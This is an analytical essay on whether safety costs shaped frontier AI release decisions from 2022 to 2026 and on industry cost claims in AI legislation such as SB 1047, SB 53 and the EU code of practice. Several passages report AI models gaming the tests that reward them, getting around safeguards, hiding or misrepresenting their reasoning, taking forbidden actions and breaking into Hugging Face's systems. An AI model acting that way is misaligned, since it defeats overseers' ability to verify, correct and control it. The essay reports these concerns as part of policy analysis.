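Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. It said then that it had preferred to use the model for safety research and had not wanted to speed up AI progress by showing what the model could do. In the meantime OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took most of the public's attention, so the delay probably did Anthropic serious commercial harm. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, however, since Anthropic was a small company with no finished product and published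 its explanation only after ChatGPT's success.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work on safety and alignment. The model also became more useful during those months, so the delay wasn't purely a sacrifice for safety. OpenAI had asked forecasters how its timing would affect competition between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. OpenAI launched without that further delay and didn't publicly explain how it had weighed their advice.

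The evidence is stronger for the hurried launches of early 2023. Google had kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public, and its executives cited the risk to the company's reputation. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google had opened its chatbot Bard to the public. Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled colleagues who thought Bard wasn't ready. At Microsoft, according to The New York Times, an executive told colleagues that it would be a fatal error at that moment to worry about things they could fix later. Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon insulted and threatened some users, and the company limited the length of conversations. Google released Bard while it still had worries about chatbots because delay had become a greater competitive risk, which makes this the clearest early case of such pressure deciding a release.

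In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers now had days for work that had taken months with GPT-4, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can make a shorter test as thorough as a longer one, but one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

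Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Critics said the card lacked detail and accused Google of neglecting its transparency promises. Google said it had tested the model before release. A model card costs far less to produce than the tests it describes, and no evidence has emerged that Google delayed this one to save money or time.

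Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. The release was days away, rivals were launching their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion. If the model could provide such help, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards before an ordinary release. Until those were in place, the company would have to weaken the model, block some of its answers or hold it back.

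The testers, who were at a security conference, offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei told them that they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". Competition clearly weighed on the decision, but he accepted the delay. It lasted only a few days, however, and the account relies heavily on his own recollection. Because the result was reassuring, he never had to choose between a long delay and a dangerous release.

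### Mythos Preview

The public learned of Anthropic's plans for Claude Mythos Preview by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who searched for them. One was a draft announcement of the model, in which Anthropic warned of a coming wave of AI-driven hacking and planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their software.

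The draft, written at least twelve days before the official announcement, contained a commercial reason for caution as well as a safety one. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and saying it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. In the system card, it attributed the decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills, which included finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

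There was good evidence of the danger. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview reproduced flaws and wrote working exploits for them on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests for such dangers, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands.

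Some people suspected that Anthropic simply couldn't serve more customers. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) noted in May that this accusation had grown louder as Anthropic's services became unreliable and outside analysts questioned how large an advance Mythos was. Anthropic said that safety was its only motive. That is hard to accept in full, because the leaked draft shows that the company had planned to cut the model's running costs before selling it widely.

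The terms of the restricted release give some evidence on each side. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme for defenders, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic gave away up to $100 million in credits. Those credits would buy up to 800 billion output tokens, which is a lot for a company short of computing to give away, but little compared with what serving the general public would require. By November, Mythos 5.2 cost less than a third as much per token. The lower price fits the plan to make the models cheaper to run before a wide release, although competition also affects prices.

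Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity of demonstrating its strongest model to some of the world's largest software buyers. That benefit doesn't make the hacking risk less real. Anthropic later expanded the programme and estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on what it would otherwise have done. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. OpenAI was also finishing a similar model for a small group of approved companies, so Anthropic was not leaving the whole market to its closest rival. In October, Amodei estimated that the delay had lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead, but nothing published from February to April shows the company comparing that loss with the danger. The hacking risk is the best-supported reason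 for the restriction, and it remains unproven whether safety costs influenced the decision.

### The price of releasing Fable 5

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class for general use. In April it had made wider access conditional on better safeguards, and it now considered them good enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable cost twice as much as the company's Opus models.

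In this case, Anthropic explained its trade-off. It accepted the extra false alarms so that it could make Fable's other abilities widely available without further delay. Anthropic would have had little reason to block so many harmless requests if precise safeguards had been quick and cheap to build, so the time and expense of building them determined the form of the release.

Whether it also decided the date is less clear. The launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing (Fortune, 2026). A new flagship product helps a company about to sell shares, but no document or witness has shown that the listing set the schedule. The less restricted version stayed limited after the launch. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

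### Astra

OpenAI made a similar trade-off with Astra. It had slowed the model in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, as its policy required. On September 1, 25 days after announcing the slowdown, it said that Astra had reached the critical level and would soon be released broadly. Only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it.

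The danger delayed Astra less once it was confirmed than when it was only suspected. With safeguards in place, OpenAI treated it as a reason to limit some users' access, but no longer to withhold the model.

OpenAI's policy is the best explanation for the slowdown, because the company adopted it before knowing what Astra could do. But OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, the loss of senior safety staff and a federal review of new models. In August, while the work was still under way, it complained of "great cost and delays", so cost was a concern. Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard companies find it to verify alignment. Cost was therefore a contributing factor, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it shortened the wait.

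### Delays the government imposed

Two of the summer's best-known delays are weak evidence of what companies will give up for safety, because the companies opposed them. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

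In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the reported method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government eased the order in stages. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned for all users on July 1, 19 days after access was suspended.

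The government's motives are hard to judge because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, it had not published the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its models as dangerous. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

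The case also shows that Anthropic objects to only some forced delays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a release after independent testing. He wants that power limited to four kinds of danger and protected against political favouritism. In June, Anthropic complained that the government had used such a power without a transparent process.

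Two weeks after the order, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had shown officials the model for a month and expected a staggered release, but it did not expect them to approve each customer. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 companies got access on June 26. OpenAI assessed the model as below the "critical" level, so its own policy gave it no reason to delay the release.

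OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. The company scheduled the general launch for July 9, which was 13 days after the limited one.

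These delays could still influence later decisions. A company that has lost its newest product for 19 days has a commercial reason to strengthen its safeguards, even if it thinks the government overreacted. Anthropic added a stricter classifier and promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside their testers, and a large amount of computing power. Some of its later safety spending may therefore be necessary to keep its models on the market.

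### Verdicts on the cases

| Case | Decision | Main rival explanation | Influence of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Held back for nearly a year | Unfinished product | Unproven |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Six months of safety work | Unfinished product | Unproven |
| Bing and Bard, 2023 | Hurried launches | Publicity | Decisive |
| OpenAI models, 2024–25 | Shorter safety tests | More efficient testing | Contributory |
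| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Late model card | Experimental release | Unproven |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Several days of extra tests | None strong | Contributory |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited to partners | Expensive to run | Unproven |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Released with broad blocks | Stock market listing | Decisive for its form, unproven for its date |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Withdrawn | Government order | Unproven |
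| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Limited to about 20 companies | Government request | Unproven |
| Astra, August–September 2026 | Slowed, then released with limits | Response to security failures | Contributory |

The role of safety costs is easier to detect when a company rushes a launch than when it delays one. Employees upset by a rushed launch may show reporters internal emails, whereas the evidence for a careful delay comes mostly from the company, which wants credit for it. The table may therefore understate how often companies knowingly made sacrifices for safety. It may also omit rushed launches that nobody complained about.

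### What a company keeps when it withholds a model

A company can keep using a model internally while it delays the release, so a delay may sacrifice less of its lead than it appears to. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 105 days before the general release of Fable 5. Before widespread internal use, it set aside 24 hours to review the model's alignment, the first time it had held such a review at that stage.

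Suppose a company has a model that makes its research 25% faster and would bring in $1 billion a month if sold. The table shows the company's position after four months (the numbers are invented).

| Choice | Sales | Research progress |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model and use it internally | $4 billion | 5 months' worth |
| Withhold it but use it internally | 0 | 5 months' worth |
| Withhold it and don't use it | 0 | 4 months' worth |

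Only the last choice slows the research. In the second row, the company loses sales but can use the computing it would have spent on customers for more experiments. Its rivals can't test the model, build on it, or train a cheaper model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards against distillation. Withholding a model could even lengthen a company's lead.

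A real company would fare somewhat worse, because sales pay for the computing behind the next model and customers find faults that employees miss. How much a model speeds up research is also uncertain. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of compressing two years of AI progress into one, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Companies can still make substantial use of models they don't release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic risk report on an unreleased model that brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, autonomous work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell. A company can thus keep a model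 internal for reasons unrelated to safety while using it to help build later models.

This changes how to read Amodei's claim about the Mythos delay. Anthropic probably did lose part of its lead in products customers could buy, but it was much less likely to lose its lead in research because its staff had the model throughout. Delays that stop training, such as OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's six-week postponement, are better evidence that a company will give up progress. So are limits on using a new model for AI research, of which Anthropic's planned 14-day wait is a small example.

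Withholding a model from release also protects the public only partly, because it prevents misuse by customers but not harm that the model causes on its own. Anthropic conducted its 24-hour review because it feared that Mythos Preview might damage the company's systems, and early internal versions occasionally took forbidden actions. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were also unreleased.

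### The November debate among employees

By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Some employees thought the problems were fixable. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, or to keep future ones for internal use.

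Mills's sources worried most about two technical problems. The first is that models trained by reinforcement learning learn to exploit the tests that reward them, and more capable models do this better, sometimes by getting around safeguards. The second is that researchers rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid or misrepresented. If they are right, a company could test a model for months and still not know whether it was safe.

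Employees have voiced similar fears for years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

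The November account is the first to include doubt about whether a model can be made safe at all. In the earlier cases, companies asked how much testing a release needed or how many false alarms were acceptable. If no known method can make a model safe, the company has to withhold it, and the cost of safety is everything the release could have earned. A firm that has spent billions of dollars on such a model has a strong reason to decide that the doubters are wrong.

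Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first. This is evidence that they mistrust executives, but not that executives have put profit first with these models, which remained unreleased. The article also doesn't establish how common this fear is. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

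OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Some of the people Mills spoke to favor keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic already does something like this with Claude Security, its code-scanning product. A company that did this could keep much of the revenue as well as the research advantage, so withholding the model would cost it very little. The public would be safer from misuse, but outsiders would have fewer chances to find out what the model can do.

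## Cost claims in debates over AI law

Lawmakers who want to require testing, reporting or delay have to estimate what those requirements will cost, and most of their information comes from the companies that would pay. The best-documented example is California's 2024 bill SB 1047. Companies objected in public letters and lawmakers rewrote parts of the bill, but the governor still vetoed it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

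State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers had to adopt a safety and security protocol before training such a model, and to be able to shut the model down. They also had to assess the risks, add reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits. The aim was to prevent catastrophes, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

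Early versions of the bill created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred. Developers who lied about their testing risked a perjury charge. Other provisions protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to check the identity of their largest customers, and set up a public computing service for researchers.

### The costs the companies alleged

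Anthropic (2024) told lawmakers in July that it had applied its own safety policy, which was similar to what the bill would require, to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for any company rich enough to train a covered model. But it opposed the bill as it stood. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic therefore thought officials who had never built a frontier model might well require measures that were burdensome and ineffective.

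OpenAI (2024) claimed more broadly that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, partly to keep ahead of China. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object in its letter to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks. It didn't say which duty would be too expensive.

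Meta complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist", since nobody had agreed on tests for catastrophic risk (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). It also said that the bill put unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models. Google warned that California would become "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024).

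OpenAI and Anthropic did not estimate the bill's burden in dollars. NetChoice (2024), a trade group, predicted "burdensome compliance costs" without giving a figure. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders wrote in a letter that the bill could "kill California tech", although very few startups could spend $100 million training a model.

The threat to leave the state was weak, because the bill applied to companies that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters. A company could have avoided the bill's requirements only by giving up its Californian customers. Representative Zoe Lofgren raised that possibility in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Wiener pointed out that technology companies had also predicted an exodus before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that the exodus never happened.

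The case about open models was stronger. A company that runs its own model can monitor users and close accounts, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. A duty to prevent misuse might therefore be impossible to meet, however much the company spent. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway, though the law might have widened that lead.

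### What the companies got changed

The Assembly's appropriations committee amended the bill in mid-August. Anthropic had submitted a list of requested changes, which can be compared with the amendments.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
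| Make the quality of a safety plan count when courts decide liability | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Deadline remained too short for Anthropic |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Still too broad for Anthropic |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and what Anthropic had proposed. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain, and it said the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". OpenAI sent a letter opposing the same version that day. Both companies expected the bill to cover them.

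Other opponents acknowledged the changes but still opposed the bill. In a letter published by the technology trade group CCIA (2024), a business coalition noted the removal of the perjury provision but said that liability for what other people did with a model would still prevent companies from releasing large open models. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but still saw substantial problems. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the amended bill gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Critics of the old regulator could easily see the board as its replacement.

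Lawmakers clearly changed the bill's text in response to claims about burden. These claims were most effective against particular clauses that lawmakers could replace with something milder, such as the perjury penalty. Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers made the changes it requested, and it probably influenced the wording more than companies that wanted no bill, though others also asked for several of the same amendments.

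### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because small specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky.

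The veto message mentions the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public and notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but it doesn't mention the cost of compliance. Its main argument also conflicts with the startups' complaint, since a law based on risk instead of size would apply to many small developers that SB 1047 didn't cover.

Newsom's veto message may not give all of his reasons. He had told an audience in May that overregulation could leave the state "in a perilous position", and the industry had lobbied hard. Fear of losing the industry probably contributed to the veto, but nothing in the message suggests that an estimate of compliance costs did. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having, publishing and following a safety policy. Senator Wiener replied, in a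 statement released by his office, that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### Lighter laws in three states

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December, after negotiating changes to the version legislators had passed.

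| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models costing over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum first fine | 10% of the cost of training computing | $1 million | $1 million |

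SB 53 omits the duties in SB 1047 that were most likely to delay a model's release. SB 1047 would have given a developer that couldn't show reasonable care a legal reason not to release a model, while SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions truthfully. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report incidents, the same deadline Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully a year earlier.

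New York's legislators first voted to ban the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to allow fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law drops the ban and cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois, however, later brought back one of the heavier duties in SB 1047. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

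The companies complained much less about the new laws. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 while saying it would rather have federal rules than "a patchwork of state regulations". Meta called the law a positive step. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government, so its concern was now duplicate requirements. The burden looked modest because the leading developers had already made voluntary commitments that the bill "codifies", according to a press release from Senator Wiener's office. A company that already publishes a safety framework has little more to do, so its mild reaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to a law that required it to change its practices.

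### An official figure for compliance

One of the few official estimates concerns the European Union's AI Act. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system for a high-risk AI product, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain, or at most about €400,000 in the first year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or roughly $127,000 a minute, so it took in the equivalent of that first-year cost in about four minutes.

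Frontier developers have heavier duties than the makers of recruitment software. But even if compliance cost them a hundred times as much, or about €40 million, that would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. For a developer just over the states' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, the same amount would be about 9% of a year's revenue. Paperwork could therefore be a serious expense for a company trying to catch up, even though it is a minor one for the leaders.

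These figures cover documents and staff, but not the cost of any product delay a law causes. For a company with Anthropic's sales, that cost could be far higher.

### Europe's code of practice

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply widely, but its safety and security chapter, which requires a risk framework, evaluations and incident reports, applies only to the most capable models.

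OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty, went well beyond the Act and would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it. Google signed but warned that the code could slow Europe down, especially if it delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

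Meta still faces compliance costs after refusing to sign the code, because the Act applies regardless and a company outside the code has to persuade the regulator in some other way that it complies. The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $165 billion in 2024, so 3% would be nearly $5 billion, thousands of times the maximum fine for a first violation in California or New York.

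Dozens of European business leaders, including Mistral's chief executive, had asked the Commission that month to suspend parts of the Act for two years, citing its effect on competitiveness. The Commission kept the August 2025 start date for general-purpose models, though regulators couldn't impose fines until a year later. Mistral then signed the code, so it evidently didn't think the rules were unworkable, despite its complaint.

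### The push to override the states

In the United States, the main cost argument since 2025 has been about the number of laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and says a federal law would help only if it replaced the state rules.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with federal rules. Supporters argued that companies subject to fifty state legislatures would lose to Chinese developers, who answer to one government. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing the need to win the AI race.

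The argument that a patchwork of state laws raises costs is plausible for AI products in general, since states have introduced hundreds of bills on subjects from hiring to deepfakes. It is weaker for frontier safety laws. When two states require much the same document, a developer can write it once, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Unless the laws contradict each other, the cost is closer to that of following the strictest law than to the combined cost of following each one separately.

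The argument about competition with China has a similar weakness. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan would barely shorten a lead of 6 to 12 months. A law that made them wait before using their newest models, which Amodei proposed in November 2026, would shorten it much more.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei offered the proposals as an outline for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. They would require:

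- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, with public disclosure of serious incidents
- tests by the government or by organisations it licenses, and a government power to block both releases and internal training
- outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve future ones
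- capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety and security

The first and third resemble what leading companies already do or have promised. The others could cost them a great deal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, calls the blocking power and the thresholds together "something close to a license to train". Parekh also notes that Amodei had considered limiting the computing used for research and now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. A limit on computing would have directly reduced demand for chips.

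Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. That puts him at odds with the administration. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Lifland, who also criticized Anthropic's pretraining delay, supports the first three principles and accepts that the government should be able to block models. But he expects endless disputes over those decisions because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

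### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company wants AI developers to agree on those limits and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

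The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of the log-probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and applies to any language model, but it is a poor measure of particular dangers. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking while its ability to predict ordinary text stayed about the same.

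As Parekh points out, OpenAI did not propose a government role, a waiting period or any means of enforcement. In a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". This criticism is harsh, because a company that accepted the principle would have to hold back a model whose safeguards fell short. But nobody can say what the proposal would cost OpenAI until someone sets the first limit.

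### How a 60-day wait becomes a 126-day delay

Amodei's more concrete proposal is a waiting period that would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Meanwhile, a company could sell its new model but couldn't use it to make future models more capable. Anthropic did the reverse with Mythos Preview, which its staff used before the public could.

Under the 14-day version Anthropic is trying, staff may still use a new model for safety and security work. Parekh adds that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these steps, so investors don't seem to have expected them to cost much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

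Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They used a simulation by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research and so speed up the development of later systems. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

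The delays are short because research doesn't stop during the wait. The company carries on with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days costs:

lost research time = W × (1 − 1/k)

Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster, so k is 1.25 (an invented figure). With a 60-day wait, a company then loses 60 × (1 − 0.8) = 12 days of progress. If ten such models come between now and superintelligence, the total is 120 days. Once new models arrive less than 60 days apart, a company falls more than one model behind and loses more each time. The simulation is much more detailed than this formula, but its result also depends on how much each model improves on the last and how many models there are.

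Longer waits also seem to produce less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait produces about 2.6 days of delay for each day waited, and a 60-day wait about 2.1. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. At the 60-day rate, one extra year would require a wait of about 174 days, and probably more if the rate keeps falling.

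Lifland gives comparable figures for a wait of 60 to 90 days, of about two months until AI fully automates AI research and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he considers generous. The figures are the middle of a very wide range. Since both estimates come from the same model, their agreement doesn't confirm either. If real progress depends more on computing power or slow experiments than the simulation assumes, losing the newest model for two months would matter less.

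The assumption that the rule covers every improvement is the easiest to doubt, because Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the rule by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them significant by itself. A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to prevent this. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and a waiting period would apply as soon as any version was substantially better than the last model to complete a waiting period. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

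Critics who want a complete halt find the 14-day trial almost insulting. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Even if research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

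If China did not adopt the same rule, the 126-day delay could still erase about 35% of a 12-month US lead, or 69% of a 6-month one. Chinese developers might not gain the full 126 days, because some of their progress depends on copying American models, which would also arrive later. Even so, the argument about competition with China is much stronger against this rule than against state reporting laws.

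### Do safety laws protect the leaders?

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get the government to write rules that serve them instead of the public. The accusation could be true even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, because a company can believe in a rule that also hurts its competitors.

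There is a serious economic argument that AI safety laws favor large developers. A large developer already has a safety framework, evaluators and lawyers, so a law requiring them adds little to its costs. A new competitor has to pay for them before it has much revenue. If an agency can also block training, companies with staff in Washington will be better at getting its approval, and their former employees may eventually run the agency. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, warned that SB 1047 would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry".

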